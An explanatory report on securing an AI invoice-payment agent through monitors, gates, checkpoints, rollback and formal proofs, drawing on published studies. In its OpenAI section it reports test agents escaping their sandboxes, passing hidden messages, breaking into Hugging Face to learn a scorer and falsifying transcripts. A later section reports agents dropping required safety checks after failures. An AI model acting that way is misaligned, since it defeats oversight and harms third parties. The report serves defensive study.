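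p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attack in 1,320 runs of APPA. If those runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.23%, or about one in 440. Parallax, with its default settings, let through all 50 legitimate actions, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as 5.8%, which would mean up to 580 false alarms a day for the invoice assistant. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious formula, which gives an upper bound of 0.038% for no false alarms in 10,000 trials. Even that rate would mean almost four false alarms a day, or about 40 for every violation the firm's detector would catch.

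Repeated trials are often not independent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.42%. But the test consisted of 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the test provides little more information than 72 trials, and the bound rises to 4.1%. The test also provides little evidence of the classifier's contribution, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode.

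These bounds apply only to inputs like those in the test. An attacker who finds an invoice that gets past the detector can send variations of it every day, and the 0.23% bound does not limit how often they succeed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, looked for weaknesses in auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement was not limited to known attacks.

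The firm can measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic. About 30,000 harmless actions without an alarm would put the rate below 0.01%, and the assistant performs that many in three days. Missed violations are much harder to measure. At one violation every ten days, the firm would need about 520 days to collect 52 real cases, the number in Anthropic's sample, so it will have to plant artificial violations, which may look different from real ones.

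### From a warning to a response

Detecting a problem does not ensure that anyone acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample excludes every run in which an alarm led to a successful repair, so it does not show how often alarms fail in general. Another limitation is that a language model annotated the runs. Still, the study suggests that a separate monitor could find useful evidence that the agents ignore.

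People can also overlook the importance of a warning, as happened at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026, agents in its internal tests of hacking ability got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents, which it was not supposed to contact |
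| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the people in charge do not know what the messages mean, and testing later resumes |
| 11 and 12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
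| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |

OpenAI identified its agents as the source nine days after the break-in began and one day after the alert. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement on 21 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that they were already invalid.

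OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It also did not run its monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, on these tests. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that group. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

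OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. Better detection might not have been enough, since a team had already seen early signs in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

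The investigation also shows why an agent must not be able to edit its own log. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The figure is approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents to review the transcripts, and it describes those reviewers as often unreliable.

OpenAI has since connected its monitors to automatic alerts and set a deadline for responding to them. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At an even pace, the invoice assistant would take about 200 actions in that time, some of which could be payments.

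## Rolling back after a violation

When an alarm turns out to be real, the firm has to stop the task and repair whatever the violation changed. Suppose text in a hostile invoice has altered the assistant's stored notes on a supplier, and the assistant has since sent a payment and emailed the supplier twice. The firm can restore the notes from a checkpoint, but that won't reverse the payment or recall the emails.

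### What a checkpoint restores

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 agent systems that save checkpoints and studied five of them closely:

| System | What a rollback restores | When the system saves |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state: messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each step of the workflow |
| CrewAI | Framework state: task progress, outputs, agents' memory | After each completed task, by default |
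| Hermes | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation | Before changing files or running a command it recognises as destructive |
| Cline | Project files, task history, or both | After file changes and terminal commands |
| E2B | A whole sandbox: files, memory and running processes | When the developer's program requests it |

Framework state is the record that the agent's software keeps of its own work. Restoring it does not undo changes to files. To restore files, Hermes and Cline copy them into a separate version history. These histories are incomplete. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and skips files larger than 10 megabytes. A snapshot of the whole sandbox covers more but takes more time and storage, and misses any conversation history stored outside the sandbox.

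No checkpoint in the table includes the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point because the context is data, but whether a change in the world can be undone depends on the action.

### Compensation

Database researchers faced a similar problem with transactions that took too long to run as one indivisible unit. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long transaction into steps T₁ to Tₙ that each take effect immediately. Every step has a compensating action C. If the saga fails after step k, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

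T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

For the invoice assistant, T₁ could reserve money in the budget, T₂ could pay the supplier and T₃ could email a confirmation. The compensating actions would then be to email a correction, request a refund and release the reserved money. These actions add new events rather than returning the system to a state in which the original steps never happened. The supplier will still have read two contradictory emails. The refund may arrive late, incur a fee or never come, and an attacker who received the money will presumably not return it.

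Several agent systems use this idea. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), developers declare which action compensates for which. The software logs what the agent does and, if a task becomes unrecoverable, runs the compensating actions, latest first. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it builds the workflow. *POLAR* (2026) criticises SagaLLM and a related system because people can audit the recovery path only after it has run. Declared pairs suit the firm better because someone can check the refund procedure before the assistant pays anybody.

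Tools rarely supply the information this requires. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, provides hints that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these hints do not directly state which action reverses the tool's effect, who may perform it, what it costs or how long it remains possible. The firm would have to find out for itself how long its bank accepts recalls.

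A compensating action can also cause harm. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) blocks any compensation that would reverse a step on which later steps still depend, such as refunding a reservation after goods that rely on it have shipped. It also forbids a repair from removing the evidence that triggered it unless a check confirms that the problem is gone. Otherwise, an agent could "repair" a failing test by deleting it. Chang and Geng prove that the evidence rule holds relative to constraints the builder writes, as long as nothing bypasses the gate that enforces them. The proof does not cover the system's Python code. The software also enforces the rule about dependent steps, but they give no separate proof of it.

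### How a correct rollback can produce an invalid state

Wu and colleagues model an agent system as a set of components that change separately, such as the conversation, the files and a subagent. A checkpoint covers some set K of them. After a rollback at time t, the system is in this state:

X = (sᵢ for each component i in K, ρⱼ for each component j outside K, Wₜ)

Here sᵢ is a saved state, ρⱼ is whatever state an uncovered component happens to have, and Wₜ is the outside world at time t. Every part can be genuine even though the combination never existed. The requirement they propose, execution continuity, is that everything the agent relies on after a rollback must fit a history that could have happened without one. They identify five ways to break it, none of which requires a damaged checkpoint:

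| Failure | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | The checkpoint omits a component that the task needs | An agent checks a configuration file and records that it passed. After a crash, the record returns but the file reverts to an unchecked template. |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | Components come back from different moments | The conversation dates from after a successful test, and the code from before the fix that made it pass. |
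| External mismatch | The world has changed since the checkpoint | A restored mailing list still includes an employee who has left. |
| Divergent replay | The agent repeats a random step and gets a different result | A random sample of tests finds a defect. After the rollback, a new sample misses it. |
| Unrecorded effect | The rollback erases the record of an action whose effect remains | An agent creates a login credential but fails before recording it. It then creates another, and nobody keeps track of the first. |

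To measure how often these failures occur, Wu and colleagues took 347 tasks from two benchmarks that cover terminal work, databases and a simulated household. They ran each task in all five systems, which gave 1,735 runs. In each run they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own mechanism, and a group of AI agents looked for the five failures. The researchers then inspected every case by hand and found that the agents' labels were 99.5% accurate. The table shows the share of runs with each failure:

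| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

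LangGraph and CrewAI leave files out of their checkpoints, which explains their high rates of incomplete coverage. Hermes and Cline include files but can restore them to a different point in time than the conversation. E2B avoids both problems inside the sandbox by saving everything at once. The systems save at different moments, so this comparison doesn't rank their security. For example, E2B has no automatic schedule for snapshots, so the team took one after every tool call.

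The percentages also count hazards, not actual breaches. Wu and colleagues used a broad definition, treating state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. Still, the hazards are often exploitable. The team built attacks from 30 sampled findings, and all 30 worked.

The firm can't rely on the low rate of unrecorded effects, because few of the benchmark tasks changed anything in an outside service, whereas the invoice assistant does so with every payment and email.

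The wording of a saved state can also cause a mismatch. The saved states in the study contained 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on the circumstances, including 222 uses of "now". If the assistant saves a plan on Tuesday to pay everything due "today" and the firm restores it on Thursday, the assistant may pay the wrong invoices, so the plan should include the date.

### Keeping a record that survives the rollback

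Changing when the assistant saves its checkpoint is unlikely to prevent both repeated and skipped payments. Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, interrupting each one between the action and the checkpoint and then resuming it. When the action came first, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, because the agent had no record of the action and could repeat it. When the checkpoint came first, recovery went wrong in 93 cases, because the agent had recorded an action that never took place and could skip it.

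The remedy requires support from the outside service. Many payment systems accept an idempotency key, a unique code that identifies a request. If the assistant sends the same key twice, the bank recognises the repetition and pays once. However, Wang and colleagues warn that an agent's model rewrites its request on each attempt. A key derived from the request's wording or exact contents may therefore differ the second time.

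The firm's orchestrator should therefore assign one key to each approved payment and save it before contacting the bank. Chang and Geng similarly record each external action in a permanent log before it leaves the system. The log has to be outside the checkpoint, or the rollback would erase it. After a rollback, the orchestrator compares the log with the bank's records before the assistant continues. If the bank does not support keys, the orchestrator needs some other way to find out whether a payment went through, and a person should decide the unclear cases.

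### How well agents recover

Few studies of agents with lasting memory address recovery. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works and found that 269 deal with retrieving stored information, while only 27 offer any form of rollback. Those 27 cover restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished workflow and reversing an external effect, the last of which is the rarest. Ding and colleagues also note that AppWorld and τ-bench, two benchmarks for agents that act through tools, score whether an action was correct but not whether an agent could trace and undo a wrong one.

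The survey also reports that agents often summarise what they have stored, and that deleting the original usually leaves the summary in place. If the assistant had already copied the attacker's account number from the altered supplier notes into a monthly overview, restoring the notes alone would leave the number there.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured recovery in *AgentRewind*. Their software saves the agent's context and project files together before each model decision. A stuck agent can pick an earlier checkpoint, write a note on what it has learnt, and continue from there with the note in its context. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% without rollback and 87.8% with it.

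In a more direct test, the agent continued each of 50 failed runs in two ways, starting from identical copies. Carrying on from the failed state rescued 8% of the runs, and rewinding rescued 30%. Most of the runs therefore still failed, even with a good rollback mechanism.

Removing parts of the mechanism showed how much they depend on each other:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full rollback | 87.8% |
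| Files restored, context not restored | 65.9% |
| Context and files restored, no note | 51.2% |
| Context restored, files not restored | 43.9% |
| No rollback | 62.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without restoring the files was worse than not rolling back. Wu and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch, in which the agent restarts from an earlier point in its reasoning but works with files that its abandoned attempt changed.

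These were ordinary mistakes, however. After a boundary violation, the note that helps an agent avoid repeating an error could also carry a hostile instruction from the abandoned run into the restored one. The firm should treat such a note as untrusted, or have ordinary software write it in a fixed form. AgentRewind also cannot undo anything outside the project's files, and it relies on an external check to alert the agent that it is stuck.

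Choosing the checkpoint is difficult because an error may occur long before its first visible sign. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered about a fifth of the way through and became visible much later. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. In the other four, state that the agent shared with others was contaminated. If an employee's request to the invoice assistant is wrong, a rollback doesn't correct the request, and the assistant may act on it again.

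### Recovering without losing the safeguards

An agent looking for another way to finish a task may drop a safety check. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a report before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may upload the report unscanned. In 50 runs of the paper's first experiment, agents dropped a required protection after a failure. They still completed the task in 39 of those runs, which would count as successes if only task completion were measured.

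The team then compared three arrangements in 864 runs with four models. One had no defence, and another had a gate that refused any action whose safety conditions were not met. The third had the same gate, but also told the agent which conditions were unmet and how to meet them. The agents had the same tools in every arrangement.

All 97 observed losses of protection occurred without a defence. None occurred in the 576 runs with a gate, as expected if the gate controls every relevant tool and its rules are right. But blocking alone left many tasks unfinished when the protective services failed. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance, though the estimated improvement is imprecise enough to be consistent with no improvement. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with blocking alone and 35 of 35 with guidance. Qwen Plus improved less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro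 already finished nearly everything with blocking alone.

These results support the approach in APPA, which offers approved alternatives to an agent after a refusal. If the invoice assistant receives only a refusal because the supplier register is offline, it might keep trying. It would be better to tell the assistant that the account still needs confirmation and that an employee can provide it.

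A rollback can also restore permissions that are no longer valid. Suppose a manager approves a payment at 10:00 and withdraws the approval at 10:20, and the firm then restores a checkpoint from 10:10. The restored assistant has an approval that was valid at 10:10 but has since been withdrawn. Ma and colleagues tested 112 scripted cases in which authority had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm after the recovery plan was made. A system that relied on the earlier approval allowed all 112 actions. A version that checked current authority immediately before each action refused all 112 but allowed the 32 legitimate recoveries in the test. No language model chose the actions, and the test ran locally, so it shows that the check works but doesn't measure how fast a large organisation could withdraw permissions everywhere.

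The firm should therefore look up every approval again after a restoration and check that it still covers the exact payment. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, changing a fee from 20 to 21 required a new approval, even though 21 was within the permitted limit. The firm must also keep the list of used approvals outside the checkpoint, because a rollback could otherwise make a single-use approval valid again.

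### The cost of a late alarm

How much a rollback can repair depends on how soon it begins. Suppose one task of the invoice assistant takes 2 actions a minute and 5% of its actions are irreversible. If the firm stops the task d minutes after a violation, the assistant has taken n = 2d + 1 actions, including the violation itself. If each action is equally likely to be irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them was is:

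P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

With a delay of 10 minutes, n is 21 and P is about 66%. With a delay of 1 minute, n is 3 and P is about 14%. The last column of the table shows what happens if the firm reduces the share of irreversible actions to 1%:

| Delay | Actions taken | Something irreversible, at 5% | Something irreversible, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 minute | 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 43% | 10% |
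| 10 minutes | 21 | 66% | 19% |
| 30 minutes | 61 | 96% | 46% |

The 30-minute row matches the time OpenAI now gives its staff to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity. With that delay, nearly every violation in the invoice assistant would have effects that a rollback can't undo. The delay has to include the time until someone acts on the alarm.

The real figures could be worse, because violations are not a random sample of actions. An attacker who redirects the assistant probably wants a payment or a disclosure, and the firm cannot reverse either one, however quickly it detects the violation. The firm therefore has to hold irreversible actions until the checks on them have finished.

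*Cordon* (2026) does this for whole tasks. It intercepts the agent's tool calls and delays irreversible effects until it can examine the whole task, including where the data came from, who authorised the actions and which effects are waiting. This can reveal a problem that no single call shows, such as a payment to an account that the assistant added to its notes five steps earlier. Once the effects leave the system, Cordon records what the firm would need for an audit or for compensation.

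Holding a payment for 10 minutes does little harm when the invoice is due in 30 days. As with edit automata, holding an action is harder when the next step needs the bank's reply, because the assistant then has to wait or work on another invoice. People also can't do all the checking. If 5% of 10,000 daily actions are irreversible, reviewing those 500 at five minutes each would take nearly 42 hours. Software would have to clear most of them, such as small payments to accounts the firm has used for years, and leave the unusual ones for an employee.

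## Deciding what to prove and what to monitor

The invoice firm has a limited budget for proofs and few people to review alarms, so it has to decide how to protect each boundary. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Can the builder state the boundary exactly? "The Payer pays only accounts in the register" compares account numbers, so a proof can start from it. "Mail must not hint at the balance" depends on how a supplier would read the mail. For a boundary like that, the builder needs either a stricter rule with an exact meaning or a classifier.
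2. Is the enforcing part small and stable? A short gate is cheap to verify. If only the Planner's prompt prevents a payment, the firm should first move the rule into ordinary software.
3. Can the firm reverse a violation? If so, a detector and a checkpoint may be enough. If not, a gate has to check the action first, and a proof that the gate works becomes more valuable.
4. How often will the system change, and what would the builder then have to prove again?

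For the invoice assistant, the answers might lead to these choices:

| Boundary | Exact statement? | Enforcing part | Reversible? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Reader cannot read the Payer's memory | Yes | Kernel | No | Use a proved kernel and check its configuration |
| The Payer pays only registered accounts | Yes | Short gate | Rarely | Prove the gate |
| Invoice text does not choose the tool | Yes, with listed exceptions | Plan interpreter | Sometimes | Use a proved interpreter and review the exceptions |
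| Mail does not reveal the balance | Only as a stricter rule | Order of steps | No | Prove that mail goes out before the lookup, and put a gate on late notices |
| The Reader cannot write code | No | Weights | Usually, as it has no tools | Test the Reader and restrict its output |
| Notes on suppliers stay accurate | No | Language model | Yes, if caught early | Use a detector and checkpoints |

### Proving again after a change

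A proof describes one version of a system. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, reports that the seL4 team needed about a person-year to reverify the kernel after adding a feature for replying to messages. He also quotes DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), who argued that a modified program may be as hard to verify as the original.

Many automated verifiers have a related problem. They rely on a solver that searches for a proof by rules of thumb, and just renaming a variable can make the search fail. Donaldson describes reports from Amazon that small, seemingly unrelated edits made previously verified code fail verification. In Amazon's authorisation engine, the problem grew with the code until it delayed releases.

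Donaldson expects language models to reduce these costs because they are becoming good at repairing proofs. If he is right, the 1979 argument becomes much weaker, although somebody still has to review the specification after each change.

The builder can also limit what needs a new proof by letting the parts that change most often behave arbitrarily in the proof. A proof that the gate blocks unregistered accounts, whatever the Reader returns, remains valid when the firm buys a new Reader. The effect of a change depends on what the proofs assume:

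| Change | What the firm has to redo |
|---|---|
| New model for the Reader | No proofs, if they allow it to return anything, but all measurements of its errors |
| New weights in a network whose weights are part of a proof | The proof about those weights |
| New field in the invoice data | The gate's specification and any proof that uses it |
| New tool | Its labels and gate, and the proof that no action bypasses the gates |
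| New kernel version | The kernel proof, which its developers would normally supply |

In Schuler and colleagues' symbolic seams, the contracts may include statistical guarantees about a learned module, such as how often its confidence scores are right. The firm has to repeat those measurements for every new model.

### Simplex: an unverified controller with a verified fallback

The Simplex architecture lets control engineers use a capable component that they can't verify. The component controls the machine until a verified monitor hands control to a simpler, verified fallback. *Certified Control* (2021) explains the design with two sets of states. The safe region excludes every unsafe outcome, such as a collision. The recovery region is the part of the safe region from which the fallback can always keep the machine safe.

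For example, suppose a cart moves towards a wall at no more than 10 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The fallback is to brake, which takes at most:

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

The recovery region is therefore every position at least 10 metres from the wall. If the monitor checks every half second, the cart can travel 5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to brake whenever the distance is below 15 metres. At 15 metres or more, the cart will still be at least 10 metres away at the next check. This proves that the cart never hits the wall if it starts in the recovery region, and the proof assumes nothing about how the main controller works except the speed limit.

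The builder can therefore replace the main controller without a new safety proof. *S3A* (2012) points out that the guarantee holds even if malware infects that controller. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system is guaranteed to remain safe only if the monitor and fallback both run correctly. *S3A* moves them to a separate chip to protect them.

A builder does not always need a verified fallback. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the advance proof of the fallback with checks at run time, and proved the overall design safe. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions between simulated F-16s even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA, formalised Simplex as a general template in the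 proof assistant PVS. A builder who fills in the template for a particular system also gets a safety proof for that system, and the main controller can remain a black box.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends the idea to systems of several components. Each component has a contract that lists its assumptions about the others and its own guarantees, and the architecture enforces these contracts at run time.

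### TaxiNet: proving one part and monitoring the other

An experimental Boeing system for steering aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway shows how proof and monitoring can be combined. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a conventional controller uses the estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees from it.

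Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did not try to verify the network for every possible image. They replaced the camera and network with a table of error rates, measured on 11,108 images. For the heading, the table gives these probabilities:

| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as turned one way | Estimated as turned the other way |
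|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Turned one way | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Turned the other way | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A program called a probabilistic model checker can combine this table with models of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probability of breaking either limit. The calculation assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change, so fog or a dirty lens could invalidate it.

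The team also added a guard that looks for activity inside the network that tends to accompany wrong estimates. It accepted 9,125 of the images (82.1%). When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after M rejections in a row it aborts, for example by returning control to the pilot. If rejections were independent, the chance of an abort at any one step would be:

0.179ᴹ

With M = 3 this is 0.57%, so the system would abort at least once in about 44% of runs of 100 steps. With M = 5, it would do so in about 2% of runs. Aborts would probably be more frequent in practice, because a patch of glare could spoil several images in a row.

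In a second analysis, the researchers looked for a guarantee that does not depend on error rates. Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divides the system into M₁, the controller and aircraft, and M₂, the camera and network. Let P be the safety property and A an assumption about the network's estimates. The proof uses this rule:

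if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ always satisfies A, then the whole system satisfies P

Software can calculate the most permissive A that makes the first condition true. This A allows the network to make mistakes that do not endanger the aircraft. Pasareanu considers the second condition difficult or perhaps impossible to prove, because of the network's size and the variety of surroundings. A monitor therefore checks A while the system runs and switches the system to a safe state if A fails. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it uses a version of A that refers only to the network's estimates. A drawback is that the monitor may keep stopping the aircraft.

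The firm can divide its own system the same way. M₁ is the Payer with its gate, M₂ is the Reader, and A is the statement that the account is in the register and the amount matches the purchase order. The builder proves that payments stay within the rules whenever A holds, and the gate checks A before each payment. This is easier than the TaxiNet case because the gate can look up everything A refers to.

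### What a language agent could fall back on

Simplex research mainly concerns physical machines, for which the fallback is often simple. In Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the fallback in the examples is to slow down or halt. For the invoice assistant, the closest equivalent is to hold the payment, pass it to an employee and continue with other invoices. The firm could also switch to a fixed program that uses no language model and pays only invoices that exactly match an open order.

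A payment that has reached an attacker's account is outside the recovery region, so the monitor must be a gate.

Holding payments is not always safe, however. If the gate held 1% of the assistant's actions, cases would arrive slightly faster than one employee could review them, and the backlog would grow until invoices became overdue. An attacker could cause the same backlog by sending suspicious invoices. The firm should therefore test how many cases the fallback can handle and hold only the suspicious invoice instead of stopping the whole assistant.

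### Can proofs carry the whole safety case?

Some researchers want proofs to do much more than protect individual boundaries. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a design with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model. The paper argues that this approach is necessary for AI safety and that the main alternatives are inadequate.

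Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for provably safe AI in a 2023 paper. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, and compares it to selling drugs without such bounds. Omohundro proposes putting a "gatekeeper" between an AI system and the world. The system can compute anything, but it must supply a proof with each action it proposes, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid.

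Critics doubt that anyone can write the model or the specification. Nora Ammann, who works with Dalrymple, answered two of them, Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in an early 2025 post, *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replied that a model can be incomplete if it errs on the side of caution. For example, a checker could compare each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. Such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is beyond current capabilities.

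Ammann also concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. She considers it better suited to electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that advocates cite the dangers of general AI to show that the approach is important, but their evidence that it is feasible comes from narrow, well-understood domains. This is a strong objection to a safety case that rests entirely on proof, because the approach is least feasible for the systems that worry its advocates most.

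Another of his objections is weaker, because every guarantee of this kind depends on assumptions. He called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". In the TaxiNet design, though, the monitor checks the assumption that nobody could prove.

The advocates' plans have since become more modest in one respect. Ammann now directs a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, and explains in its May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on society's resilience, and has moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Its first application is cybersecurity. Hatfield-Dodds also supports verified software, but says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

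Module boundaries are much narrower than "safe behaviour", which often favours the advocates of proof. To prove that the Payer pays only registered accounts, the builder needs to model the gate, the register and the route to the bank, but not the supplier or the economy. Omohundro makes a similar point about DNA. His gatekeeper would check only whether a sequence is on a list that a safety board has approved, not whether it is dangerous.

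Ammann's idea of requiring a unique answer also works well here. An AI system that can only give the one correct answer or decline has at most one bit of influence over the result. If an invoice's purchase order fixes both the account and the amount, a compromised Reader could control only whether the correct payment goes out.

The critics are right about the remaining boundaries. No proof about the gate can show that a supplier delivered the goods, or that the person who asked an employee to change the register was honest. A proof also cannot cover hints about the balance or the Reader's coding skill, because the firm cannot define these exactly. A proof can therefore support one step of the firm's safety case, but the evidence for other steps has to come from tests, monitors and people.

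### The designs over a year

With one violation in every 100,000 actions, the invoice assistant has 36.5 violations a year. Let N be this number, r the share that a monitor catches, and P the chance that something irreversible happens before the firm stops the task. The expected number of violations that the firm cannot fully repair is:

- with a detector: N × ((1 − r) + rP)
- with a gate: N × (1 − r)
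- with a gate and a proof that removes 90% of the violations: 0.1 × N × (1 − r)

The delay calculation gave P as about 66% for a 10-minute delay and 14% for a 1-minute delay. With r at 95%, the results are:

| Design | Violations left unrepaired per year |
|---|---|
| Detector, 10-minute delay | 24.7 |
| Detector, 1-minute delay | 6.8 |
| Gate | 1.8 |
| Gate and proof | 0.18 |

These figures rest on several assumptions:

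- Violations occur at a steady rate, and attackers do not adapt to the defences.
- The gate and the detector are equally accurate.
- The monitor is no better or worse at catching irreversible violations than reversible ones.
- Each task takes two actions a minute, and each action has an independent 5% chance of being irreversible.
- The firm repairs everything reversible after an alarm, but nothing after a missed violation.
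- An agent that the gate refuses does not find another way to do the same harm.
- The gate catches 95% of the violations that remain after the proof.
- All violations are equally serious.

The assumption about irreversible actions favours the detector. If every violation were a payment to an attacker who never returns the money, P would be 1. The detector would then leave all 36.5 violations unrepaired, however quickly the firm responded, while the gate would still leave 1.8.

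The assumption about which violations remain after the proof favours the proof, because a proof is most likely to cover the clear cases, which a gate also handles well. Suppose the proof removes 90% of the violations but none of the 1.8 that the gate would miss. The gate then catches only half of the remaining 3.65, and 1.8 still get through, as many as with the gate alone. A commenter on Ammann's post makes the general point that safety layers have to fail in uncorrelated ways. The firm should therefore aim its proofs at violations that the gate tends to miss.

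The proof may also rest on a false assumption. Let q be the probability that this is so for the whole year. In the milder case, the proof has no effect but the gate still works. In the worse case, the gate fails too, for example because a forgotten bank credential lets payments bypass it:

- proof fails alone: 0.1825 × (1 − q) + 1.825 × q
- proof and gate fail together: 0.1825 × (1 − q) + 36.5 × q

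| Chance of a false assumption | Proof fails alone | Proof and gate fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 3.8 |

A 1% chance of a shared failure triples the expected number of violations, to an average of 0.55. But 99 firms in 100 would expect about 0.18 violations, and the other would expect 36.5.

The firm can reduce this risk by monitoring the assumption, comparing the bank's statement with the gate's log every day to find any payment that bypassed the gate. If it finds and closes the bypass within a day of the first one, only one or two violations get through instead of 36.5. With a 10% chance of a shared failure, the yearly figure would then fall from 3.8 to about 0.3 to 0.4. An attacker who knew about the bypass could still send many payments on the first day, so the firm should also ask its bank to set a daily limit.
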